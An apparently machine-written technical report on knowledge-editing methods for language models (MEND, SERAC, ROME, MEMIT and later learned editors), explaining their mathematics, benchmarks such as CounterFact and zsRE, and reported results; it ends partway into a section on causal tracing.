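# Knowledge editing methods developed at universities on GPT-2 and GPT-J, and how they fared on larger models

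## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's answer about one chosen fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It stores what it can recall about the world in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. These parameters are not labelled, so nobody can look up a fact and correct it as they would in a database. In 2021 and 2022, two university groups, one at Stanford and one centred on MIT, published four editing methods: MEND, SERAC, ROME and MEMIT.

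Language models need editing partly because the facts they learn go out of date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, describe how a model trained in 2019 might still rate Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Other answers were wrong from the start. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, show a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Retraining on corrected data could fix both errors, but few organisations can afford a full training run for each correction. A lookup table that overrides the model on listed inputs takes almost no compute, but Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, point out that it fails when someone rewords the question. Another option is fine-tuning, which here means training for a few more steps on the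 corrected example alone. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this tends to overfit, so that the model gives the new answer to the exact question but misses some rewordings of it and may change its answers to unrelated questions.

### Fact triples and the transformer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and relation in ordinary words, and the model supplies the object. An edit replaces the object with a new one. In an example from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) becomes (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball).

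The format does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time. It also represents facts in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts and need two edits.

All four methods work on transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer of the GPT type splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, its hidden state. The vector passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model on which the MIT group did most of its early work). Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it:

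$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the contributions of that layer's attention module and MLP (multilayer perceptron). The state after the final layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus the contributions of every layer. Researchers often call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final-layer state of the last token in the prompt.

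Attention carries information from one position to another, and only forwards: token $i$ can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The MLP layer works on a single position at a time. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The input $x$ is the token's running sum so far, including the same layer's attention contribution, rescaled to a standard size. In GPT-J, a larger model from another maker, $x$ leaves out that contribution because the model computes attention and MLP side by side. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands $x$, and $\sigma$ suppresses many of the resulting entries to produce $k$. The second, the down-projection matrix $W_{proj}$, brings $k$ back to the original width so that the layer can add the output $m$ to the running sum. ROME and MEMIT rewrite this second matrix.

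In a GPT model, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the state at "Michael" therefore cannot reflect which Michael the prompt concerns. "Jordan", the last subject token, is the first position where the whole name is available. The state there cannot yet depend on the relation, because "plays the sport of" comes later. When the MIT group looked for where GPT models recall facts, it found that the MLP layers had their strongest effects at the last subject token.

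### Scoring an edit

Suppose someone has edited the model so that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Efficacy, the most basic test, measures whether the model assigns "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" when given the prompt used for the edit. Generalization measures whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded, for example as a direct question about which sport Jordan plays professionally. Specificity measures whether facts about other people stay the same, so the model should still output "basketball" for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. Fluency measures whether the model can write longer text without degenerating into repetition such as "baseball baseball baseball".

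Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that the vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Some researchers call efficacy "reliability", generalization "generality" or "paraphrase", and specificity "locality". The calculations vary too. The Stanford group's "edit success" averages accuracy over the edit prompt and its rewordings, while its "drawdown" measures the loss of performance on other data. Success rates from Stanford and MIT are therefore not directly comparable.

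The MIT group scores edits on CounterFact, its main test set, by comparing the probability of the true object, $o^c$ (basketball), with that of the false object the edit is meant to install, $o^*$ (baseball). An edit passes on efficacy if $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ for the edit prompt, and on generalization if the same holds for rewordings. For prompts about similar subjects, $P(o^c)$ must be greater than $P(o^*)$. An edit can pass even if the model's most probable answer is a third word. Meng and colleagues also measure fluency, using a weighted average of the entropies of two-token and three-token sequences in generated text. This score drops when the text is repetitive, so it catches damage that the probability tests miss. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100 per cent efficacy on CounterFact, but fluency fell from 621.8 to 387.8, and one fine-tuned model generated a sentence in which a musician's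 parents came from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt".

CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. Fluency stays outside it. ROME, applied to GPT-2 XL, reached 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 on the three, which gives

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0} + \frac{1}{96.4} + \frac{1}{75.4}} = 89.2$$

An ordinary average would have been 90.6, so the choice of mean hardly matters here. It matters much more when an editor scores well on some measures and badly on another. Meng and colleagues also trained a version of MEND on data like CounterFact's, and it scored 100.0 on efficacy, 97.0 on generalization and 5.5 on specificity, meaning that it installed the new answer but also spread it to nearly every similar subject. The ordinary average of those scores is 67.5, while the harmonic mean is 14.9.

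Before editing, GPT-2 XL already preferred the false object in 22.2 per cent of cases. It passed the specificity test only 78.1 per cent of the time because it did not have all the facts right, so ROME's score of 75.4 is a loss of 2.7 points.

### CounterFact and zsRE

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each built around one false fact, such as that the headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each record holds the prompt for the edit, two rewordings of it, and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the true object also holds. Gazi University's neighbours include the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet, both with headquarters in Ankara. The record also includes openings for free text. One is about the restaurants around the university's headquarters, and a model can continue it sensibly only if it uses the new location in indirect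 contexts. The vocabulary of the model's text can then be compared with that of Wikipedia articles about things that really are in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues derived the facts and prompt templates from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased prompts, and drew the neighbours from Wikidata.

The facts are deliberately false because a false object usually starts with a low probability, which makes an edit less likely to succeed by accident. Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that existing benchmarks often tested changes that the model already gave a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was. Using false facts also shows that an editing method can insert a falsehood as readily as a correction, and both of the MIT group's papers warn that a malicious user could use editing to insert falsehoods.

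The older test set, zsRE (for zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering dataset, and De Cao and colleagues were the first to use it to test edits. In the version the MIT group used, each record contains a question, a rewording of it, the true answer, and an unrelated question with its own answer. In one record, the main question is what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service (1958), and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The efficacy test is stricter than CounterFact's because the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

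The zsRE test of specificity is much weaker, though, because it checks unrelated facts. An edit about a tank is unlikely to disturb an answer about a strike, but it might well disturb answers about other tanks. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered specificity only from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects. Claims that an editor leaves other facts alone should therefore be judged by which other facts the test included. Later critics disputed whether even CounterFact separates a learned fact from a memorised response.

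### One edit, a batch or a sequence

Most of the early results describe single edits. The experimenter changes one fact, runs the tests, and restores the original weights before the next record. A practical user would more likely have hundreds of corrections to make, either in batches or in sequence. In batch editing, one update writes many facts into the same starting model. The edits in a batch must not conflict, so the same batch cannot change Michael Jordan's sport to both baseball and football. In sequential editing, each update starts from the model produced by the previous one. Mazzia and colleagues write this as $f_t = KE(f_{t-1}, B_t)$, where $KE$ is the editing method, $f_{t-1}$ the current model and $B_t$ the next edit or batch of edits.

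When a model is edited repeatedly, a later edit can undo an earlier one. The survey therefore recommends testing every edit on the final model, as well as right after making it. Damage to unrelated abilities can also accumulate over a sequence of edits.

### From Editable Neural Networks to MEMIT

The problem in its modern form dates from April 2020, when Sinitsin and colleagues, at Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, asked for edits that are reliable, local and efficient. They trained the network from the outset so that a few steps of gradient descent would correct any given mistake without disturbing much else. They tested this on a small image classifier. When the network had been trained in the ordinary way, forcing it to accept one arbitrary new label changed its test error by an average of 3.8 percentage points under plain gradient descent, and by 1.77 points under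 RMSProp, a variant that adjusts each parameter's step size separately. Their training procedure reduced the RMSProp figure to 0.86. The method requires changing how the model itself is trained, which becomes expensive for a large language model.

De Cao and colleagues, at Amsterdam and Edinburgh, removed that requirement in April 2021. Their method, KnowledgeEditor, trains a hypernetwork, a separate network that outputs changes to the model's weights, without altering how the model itself is trained. They also required edits to carry over to paraphrases. The method worked on BERT and BART, language models with somewhat over 100 million parameters in the versions that Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford later retested. But when the Stanford group ran it on four models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, its edit success never exceeded 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

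A different line of work asked where in the network the facts are. De Cao and colleagues had assumed that a model stores its knowledge across a large number of parameters, yet they noticed that their hypernetwork concentrated its changes on a small subset of components. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP layers act as key-value memories: the activations that follow the first matrix form a key, and the down-projection matrix returns the value stored under it. If that is right, one might change a fact by rewriting the value under its key, with no hypernetwork to train. The MIT group started from this idea, though it treated the whole matrix as the memory, where Geva and colleagues had looked at individual neurons. ("MIT" is shorthand here for authors at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion.)

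The four methods then appeared within about a year. In October 2021, the Stanford group published MEND, which trains small networks to convert a fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted weight change. The MIT group followed in February 2022 with ROME, which writes one fact into one down-projection matrix. In June 2022, the Stanford group published SERAC, which leaves the original weights unchanged and routes edited facts through separate parameters. MEMIT extended ROME's approach in October 2022 to edit thousands of facts in one batch.

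The two groups had somewhat different aims. Mitchell and colleagues set out to patch models already in use. *PropMEND* (2025) builds directly on their method, MEND, using a hypernetwork editor aimed at carrying new knowledge through to related questions. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said it was not meant for large-scale training.

MEND, ROME and MEMIT all require a model whose internals researchers can read and whose weights they can overwrite. Both groups therefore had to use openly released models for these methods, chiefly OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 series, Google's T5 series and models from the open research collective EleutherAI.

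| Model | Parameters | Maker | Methods that their inventors tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | OpenAI | ROME |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | EleutherAI | MEND, ROME, MEMIT |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | Google | MEND |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | EleutherAI | MEMIT |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | OpenAI | none; weights closed |

GPT-3 had been available to paying users since 2020, but only through OpenAI's interface, and it was almost nine times the size of the largest model in the four papers. Researchers could only extrapolate about whether an editor would work at that scale. Mitchell and colleagues thought that variants of MEND were likely to scale to hundreds of billions of parameters, because lighter versions of the editor had lost little performance in tests on models of 82 million and 139 million parameters.

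## Learned editors from Stanford: MEND and SERAC

Fine-tuning a model on a corrected answer involves computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to make that answer more probable. The Stanford group's first editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), trains a small network to turn this gradient into a weight change that carries over to rewordings and leaves other answers unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues chose the gradient as input because it already contains information about which weights matter for the answer. KnowledgeEditor, the earlier hypernetwork method, takes the text of the edit as input and uses it to determine how to modify the gradient.

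### How MEND shrinks the gradient

The obstacle is the size of the gradient. A down-projection matrix in GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so its gradient has about 67 million entries. Even a linear map from the gradient of a $d \times d$ matrix to two vectors of length $d$ would need $2d^3$ weights. At $d = 10{,}000$, that is two trillion weights, far more than the model being edited has.

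MEND avoids this with an exact property of gradients. Take a single token, and let $u$ be the vector that enters a weight matrix $W$, $z = Wu$ the vector that leaves it, and $L$ the fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log-probability of the new answer. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output entry $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,u_j = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

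where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $z$. A matrix of this form is called an outer product and has rank one, which means that two vectors fix all of its entries. For the GPT-J matrix the vectors have 16,384 and 4,096 entries, so 20,480 numbers contain everything that is in the 67 million. Ordinary backpropagation produces both vectors anyway.

MEND joins the two vectors into one, $c = [u; \delta]$, and passes it through two small blocks:

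$$h = c + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1c + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(c) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each $U_iV_i$ is a product of two thin matrices, which keeps the editor small. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, except for the scales $s$ and offsets $o$, which are specific to each layer. A model whose MLP layers all have the same dimensions therefore needs only two editors, one for each matrix in the layer.

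The output $g(c)$ splits back into two vectors, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and their outer product is the edit:

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

MEND also learns a separate step size $\alpha$ for each layer. When the edit contains several tokens, MEND computes one outer product per token and adds them up, so the total change can have a rank of 10 or even 100. KnowledgeEditor's mask and offset for the gradient each had rank one, however long the edit was. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that this was why KnowledgeEditor failed on edits with ten-token answers.

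The Stanford researchers applied MEND to the MLP matrices in the last three transformer blocks of GPT models, and in the last two blocks each of T5's encoder and decoder. They did not first trace where a particular fact was stored in the model, but they compared editing MLP matrices with editing attention matrices in the same blocks. On GPT-J, edit success was 0.88 for the MLP matrices and 0.54 for the attention matrices.

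### Training the editor

Training needs a collection of example edits. In one record from zsRE, the edit places Mount Andrews in South America, the rephrasing asks in which continent Mount Andrews is located, and the unrelated question asks which fictional work features Dennis Rickman. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Run the unedited model on the edit question and collect $u$ and $\delta$ for every matrix that MEND may change.
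2. Pass them through the editor and apply the resulting weight changes.
3. Test the edited model on the rephrasing and on the unrelated question.
4. Backpropagate the two losses into the editor's own parameters, and leave the original model as it was.

The two losses are

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

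and the editor minimises $0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$. The first loss falls when the edited model gives the new answer to the rephrasing $x'_e$. Since the gradient came from the original wording, the editor cannot do well by fitting that wording alone. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to compare the model's predictions for the unrelated input before and after the edit. It is zero when they are identical. Computing it over all possible answers would cost too much, so for questions Mitchell and colleagues compared the two distributions only at the tokens of the known answer.

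Two details of MEND's setup affect edit success, though how much depends on the model and the task. First, $U_1$ and $U_2$ begin as zeros, so an untrained editor returns its input unchanged, and training starts from a rescaled fine-tuning gradient instead of from noise. Second, because the entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, MEND normalizes each dimension to have mean zero and variance one over the training edits. On distilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, edit success was 0.86 with both, but fell to 0.27 without the identity start and to 0.02 without normalization. On BART-base, it fell only from above 0.99 to 0.94 and 0.97, respectively.

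### MEND's results in 2021

Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. The table gives edit success for the four largest models Mitchell and colleagues tested. GPT-Neo is an earlier model from EleutherAI, and T5-XL is a smaller version of T5-XXL.

| Model | Task | MEND | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | KnowledgeEditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
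| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | Wikipedia text | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Wikipedia text | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | zsRE questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | zsRE questions | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

MEND came first in every row, but its margin over plain fine-tuning varied widely. On T5-XXL the margin was two points, and neither method measurably reduced accuracy on other questions. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the T5 models may not have finished learning to answer questions, so any edit also trained them further on that task. MEND's advantage was clearer on the GPT models. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.125, while MEND raised it by 0.031.

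In the GPT rows, however, the edit was a Wikipedia passage with a ten-token continuation written by distilGPT-2, and the "rewordings" were the same passage with up to half of it cut from the beginning. These rows therefore do not measure factual editing, and a score of 0.88 means that GPT-J reproduced an arbitrary continuation when it saw the full or shortened passage.

MEND makes several edits at once by computing each change separately and adding the changes together. On BART-base, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.97 for five, 0.78 for 75 and 0.67 for 125. For 25 edits, the paper's text gives 96 per cent success with less than 1 per cent loss of accuracy, but its table gives 0.89 and a loss of 0.011. This report uses the table's figure because it fits the decline between five and 75 edits. Editable Neural Networks, the strongest rival in this test, fell to 0.35 at 25 edits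 and 0.11 at 125.

A single MEND edit can also change the model's answers to related questions. A T5 model with 770 million parameters named Mahindra as the maker of the Opel Astra, and MEND corrected this to Opel. The edited model still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel as well. After another edit credited *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues blamed the training data. They had chosen the unrelated inputs at random, so few were similar enough to the edit to teach the editor which answers to leave unchanged. MEND's very low specificity on CounterFact is the same fault on a larger scale.

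### SERAC: leaving the weights alone

The MEND paper also reports results for a much simpler editor, which stores the model's hidden state for each edited input and returns the stored answer whenever a new input produces a state close enough to the stored one. This lookup matched MEND on zsRE but failed completely on the Wikipedia passages, and its performance was very sensitive to the distance threshold for a match. Halving the threshold lowered edit success on zsRE from above 0.99 to 0.70, while doubling it lowered accuracy on other questions by 22 points.

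Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, replaced the fixed distance with a trained classifier. By then they suspected that gradients were a poor guide to an edit's scope, the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If an edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to Boris Johnson, its scope includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", even though that question shares little wording with the first and has a different answer. Many similar-looking questions about other politicians are outside the scope.

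Their method, SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model), has three parts around an unchanged base model. An edit memory stores each edit as text. A scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that a new input falls under a stored edit. A counterfactual model $h$, which is a second and usually smaller language model, reads the edit together with the input and produces an answer. For an input $x$ and stored edits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, SERAC finds the edit $z^*$ with the highest probability and computes

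$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{base}(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Only one edit can influence each answer, which limits interference between edits. Each edit is stored as an entry in the memory, so adding one takes no gradient computation and the order of the edits doesn't matter.

The classifier and the counterfactual model train separately. The classifier learns to output 1 when an input is in scope for an edit and 0 when it is not. The counterfactual model learns to produce the right answer from an edit and an in-scope input. The faster form of classifier turns the edit and the input into one vector each and measures the distance between them. A slower form processes both texts together with cross-attention, so it can compare them word by word.

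The group tested SERAC on four problems. The first was zsRE with ordinary rewordings. The second, a harder version, added true-or-false questions, logical consequences of the edit, and out-of-scope questions chosen to resemble it. In the third, fact-checking, an edit supplied a piece of evidence, such as the number of coronavirus cases in Idaho on a certain date, and the model had to judge claims that depended on it. The fourth replaced question-answer pairs with instructions such as "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative" to change what a chatbot says about a subject. In one demonstration, the editor turned a chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous into one that praised them, though an instruction with the opposite sentiment would be just as easy to write.

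Each cell below gives edit success, then drawdown. For the first three problems, drawdown is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed. For the chatbot, it is a KL divergence, which can exceed 1. Edits came in groups of ten, or five for the chatbot.

| Problem | SERAC | MEND | Lookup | Retrieve and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.487 / 0.030 |
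| Harder zsRE | 0.913 / 0.028 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.278 / 0.027 |
| Fact-checking | 0.877 / 0.051 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.565 / 0.01 | 0.627 / 0.01 |
| Chatbot sentiment | 0.991 / 0 | 0.494 / 2.149 | not applicable | 0.506 / 0 |

"Retrieve and prompt" uses SERAC's classifier to find the edit but puts it in the base model's prompt. Its poor results show how much the trained counterfactual model contributed. But the base models in these tests had at most 770 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger models that are better at using information in a prompt.

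With 75 simultaneous edits on zsRE, SERAC lost almost no performance, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success. Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On the harder zsRE problem, the classifier recognised 85.5 per cent of the difficult in-scope inputs, whereas the counterfactual model answered 98.7 per cent of them correctly when it received them. In fact-checking, the classifier got only 70.6 per cent of the difficult out-of-scope claims right. Many claims in that set differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths against 111,000, and a single vector for a whole sentence can easily fail to capture this difference. The group therefore used the cross-attention classifier for this problem.

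SERAC's overhead depends on the size of the base model. For question answering with T5-large, SERAC raised the time for an out-of-scope query from 87 to 92 milliseconds and memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes. In-scope queries took 31 milliseconds because the much smaller T5-small answered them. In the fact-checking test, where the base model was small, SERAC raised the time per query from 7 to 19 milliseconds and memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes. Each stored edit adds only about 3 kilobytes, but the store of edits can grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggested emptying it periodically by training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system.

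SERAC needs no access to the base model's weights, activations or gradients, so it is the only one of the four methods that could in principle have been used with a closed model such as GPT-3. The group reused one trained SERAC editor on T5 models of different sizes, with nearly identical results. But SERAC does not change what the base model has stored. When the classifier assigns a query to an edit, the small model answers it, so the answer is limited by that model's general knowledge and fluency.

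### MALMEN: from adding edits to solving for them

MEND's decline at 125 edits led other researchers to look at how it combines them. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, kept MEND's editor network but replaced the step that sums its proposed weight changes. Suppose the editor proposes the weight change $S_j$ for token $j$, whose input vector is $u_j$. On its own, this change would shift the layer's output at that token by $d_j = S_ju_j$. Because MEND sums the changes for all the tokens, the output instead shifts by $S_1u_j + S_2u_j + \dots + S_nu_j$, which includes the effect of every other edit. Two identical edits would shift it twice as far as intended, and conflicting ones could cancel each other.

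The new method, MALMEN, looks for a single change $S$ that produces each intended shift as closely as possible. With the input vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the intended shifts as the columns of $D$, it solves a least-squares problem:

$$\min_S \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2, \qquad S^* = DU^\top(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large changes and guarantees that the inverse exists when there are fewer input vectors than dimensions. Without it, training on BERT-base stopped with an error at 512 edits, and GPT-2 learned none of the facts. In the two-edit example, the least-squares solution applies roughly the intended shift to the output only once. Tan and colleagues measured a gap between the intended and actual shifts about a thousand times smaller than with addition. When they restored addition in an otherwise unchanged MALMEN, efficacy on GPT-2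 at 512 edits dropped from 99.7 to 52.2 per cent.

Training an editor on thousands of simultaneous edits also takes a lot of memory, because MEND's procedure keeps the intermediate results of both the language model and the editor for every token. MALMEN splits backpropagation into two stages, which gives the same result as a single pass. It first runs the language model on small groups of examples and accumulates the gradient for each edited matrix, which takes the same space however many edits there are. It then uses a formula to compute the gradient for each $d_j$ from the accumulated gradient, and trains the editor in small groups as well.

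With these two changes, MALMEN wrote up to 16,384 facts into GPT-J at once, over a hundred times as many as MEND could at similar quality. This took 12.25 hours on one GPU, including training, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT. After 8,192 edits, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.7 per cent of the edit prompts and 92.8 per cent of the rewordings. The test of whether other knowledge was preserved used unrelated questions from another dataset, which is a lenient test of specificity. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the edits did not work in reverse. For example, a model edited to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France could not be relied on to answer "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital.

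### RLEdit: training on whole sequences

MALMEN writes many facts in one update, but it does not solve the problem of later updates to the same model. MEND and MALMEN learn from gradients of the original model, and after a number of edits the weights are no longer those the editor trained on. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for such editors at around 100 sequential edits.

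Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences. It begins with the original model and makes one edit after another without restoring the weights, so that the editor meets the model in many partly edited states. At each step $t$ it computes a score,

$$r_t = -\big(L_{base} + L_{back} + \eta\|\Delta_t\|^2\big)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the weight change. $L_{base}$ combines MEND's two losses for the current edit. $L_{back}$ applies the same losses to the last few edits, with less weight on older ones, so that the editor pays a price for overwriting them. The last term discourages large changes. Only at the end of the sequence does RLEdit add up the scores and adjust the editor.

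Li and colleagues describe RLEdit as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent, the weight change as its action and $r_t$ as the reward. The method is simpler than most reinforcement learning, which has to estimate from trial and error how an action affected the reward. RLEdit backpropagates the summed losses into the editor, much as MEND does for a single edit.

The test consisted of 8,000 facts in 400 consecutive batches of 20, with all measurements taken after the last batch. On zsRE, RLEdit reached an efficacy of 89.4 on Llama-3-8B (from Meta), 84.4 on Gemma-2-9B (from Google) and 71.1 on Mistral-7B. MEND scored 0.0 on all three. Li and colleagues also retrained MEND's editor before each new edit, which should have removed the mismatch between the editor and the changed weights. It still scored 0.0 on two of the models and 8.8 on Gemma-2, so an out-of-date editor cannot be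 the whole explanation. RLEdit's training also includes extra terms that encourage the editor to preserve earlier edits, which MEND's training lacks.

### EMSEdit: two steps for each edit

In *EMSEdit*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that MALMEN and RLEdit both still needed a lot of training data, and that MALMEN's performance dropped sharply when it trained on only one batch. The KL loss in both editors also required a lot of computation, because it requires running the original model as well as the edited one. Computing and backpropagating this loss took 29.1 per cent of training time in batch editing and 43.2 per cent in sequential editing.

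EMSEdit makes each edit in two steps. It computes the gradient, applies the editor's change, then computes a new gradient on the partly edited model and applies a second change. To save time, it drops the KL loss and penalises only the size of the weight change. In sequential editing each step has its own editor network, while in batch editing one network handles both steps. The table compares its results on GPT-J with those of the older learned editors, all from the same paper's tests.

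| Test on GPT-J | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, 600 batches of 30 | RLEdit | 83.8 | 81.5 | 29.1 |
| | EMSEdit | 93.6 | 90.3 | 30.6 |
| CounterFact, 400 batches of 20 | RLEdit | 61.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| | EMSEdit | 94.4 | 65.6 | 44.5 |
| zsRE, one batch of 16,384 | MALMEN | 46.1 | 44.1 | 27.3 |
| | EMSEdit | 82.7 | 72.7 | 25.8 |
| CounterFact, one batch of 8,192 | MALMEN | 66.9 | 29.6 | 75.9 |
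| | EMSEdit | 99.8 | 50.1 | 61.4 |

The gains in efficacy are large, but on CounterFact the editor loses specificity. After 8,000 sequential edits with EMSEdit, GPT-J ranked the false object above the true one for more than half of the unedited neighbouring subjects. Dropping the KL loss is probably not the main cause, although it was the only part of training that checked the model's answers to unrelated questions. Li and colleagues also gave MALMEN and RLEdit a second step while keeping their KL loss, and the specificity of both methods fell too. They attribute the drop to overfitting on the new facts. Adding more steps can also reduce efficacy, which fell from 95.6 with two steps to 55.2 with four in one sequential test on Llama-3.

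MALMEN scored 46.1 on zsRE, far below what Tan and colleagues' own tests on GPT-J had suggested. The two papers prepared zsRE differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely solely on scores reported by an editor's inventors.

In the same sequential tests on GPT-J, MEND scored only 0.6 on zsRE but 42.1 on CounterFact. The CounterFact score is weak evidence of partial success, because the benchmark only compares the probabilities of two objects. MEND's specificity there was 57.9, and the two figures add up to 100, as one would expect from a model that gives the same object the higher probability regardless of the prompt.

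### What an editor needs before its first edit

Every method in this line needs a set of example edits for training. Tan and colleagues had 244,173 training records for zsRE, and Mitchell and colleagues built a set of about 68,000 passages for the Wikipedia task. Each example needs at least an edit and a rewording or other in-scope input, and every editor here except EMSEdit also needs inputs that the edit should not affect. The editor learns from these examples which inputs an edit should apply to. Every method except SERAC also requires training a new editor for each model.

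ROME needs no training on example edits, but it does need some preparation, chiefly a covariance matrix that summarises the model's internal activations on ordinary text, and a choice of which layer to edit. Learned editors are quick to use once trained. Li and colleagues measured 0.22 seconds per edit for RLEdit on zsRE, including training, and 2.56 seconds for ROME, including preparation.

It is less clear that training an editor is still worth the effort. The EMSEdit tests included *UltraEdit* (2025), which needs no training. With 18,000 sequential zsRE edits on Gemma-2, UltraEdit averaged 70.2 across efficacy, generalization and specificity, compared with 70.3 for EMSEdit and 66.6 for RLEdit. On GPT-J it trailed both, scoring 52.8 against 71.5 for EMSEdit and 64.8 for RLEdit.

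## How the MIT group traced where a fact is recalled

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT should change. They corrupted a model's information about a subject, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The technique comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues had used causal mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

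### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Tracing uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") and lets the model continue. It usually loses the answer.
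3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again, but overwrites the hidden state of one token $i$ at one layer $l$ with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds without further interference.

The third run has to be repeated for every state, and this prompt has 432 of them in GPT-2 XL (nine tokens across 48 layers).

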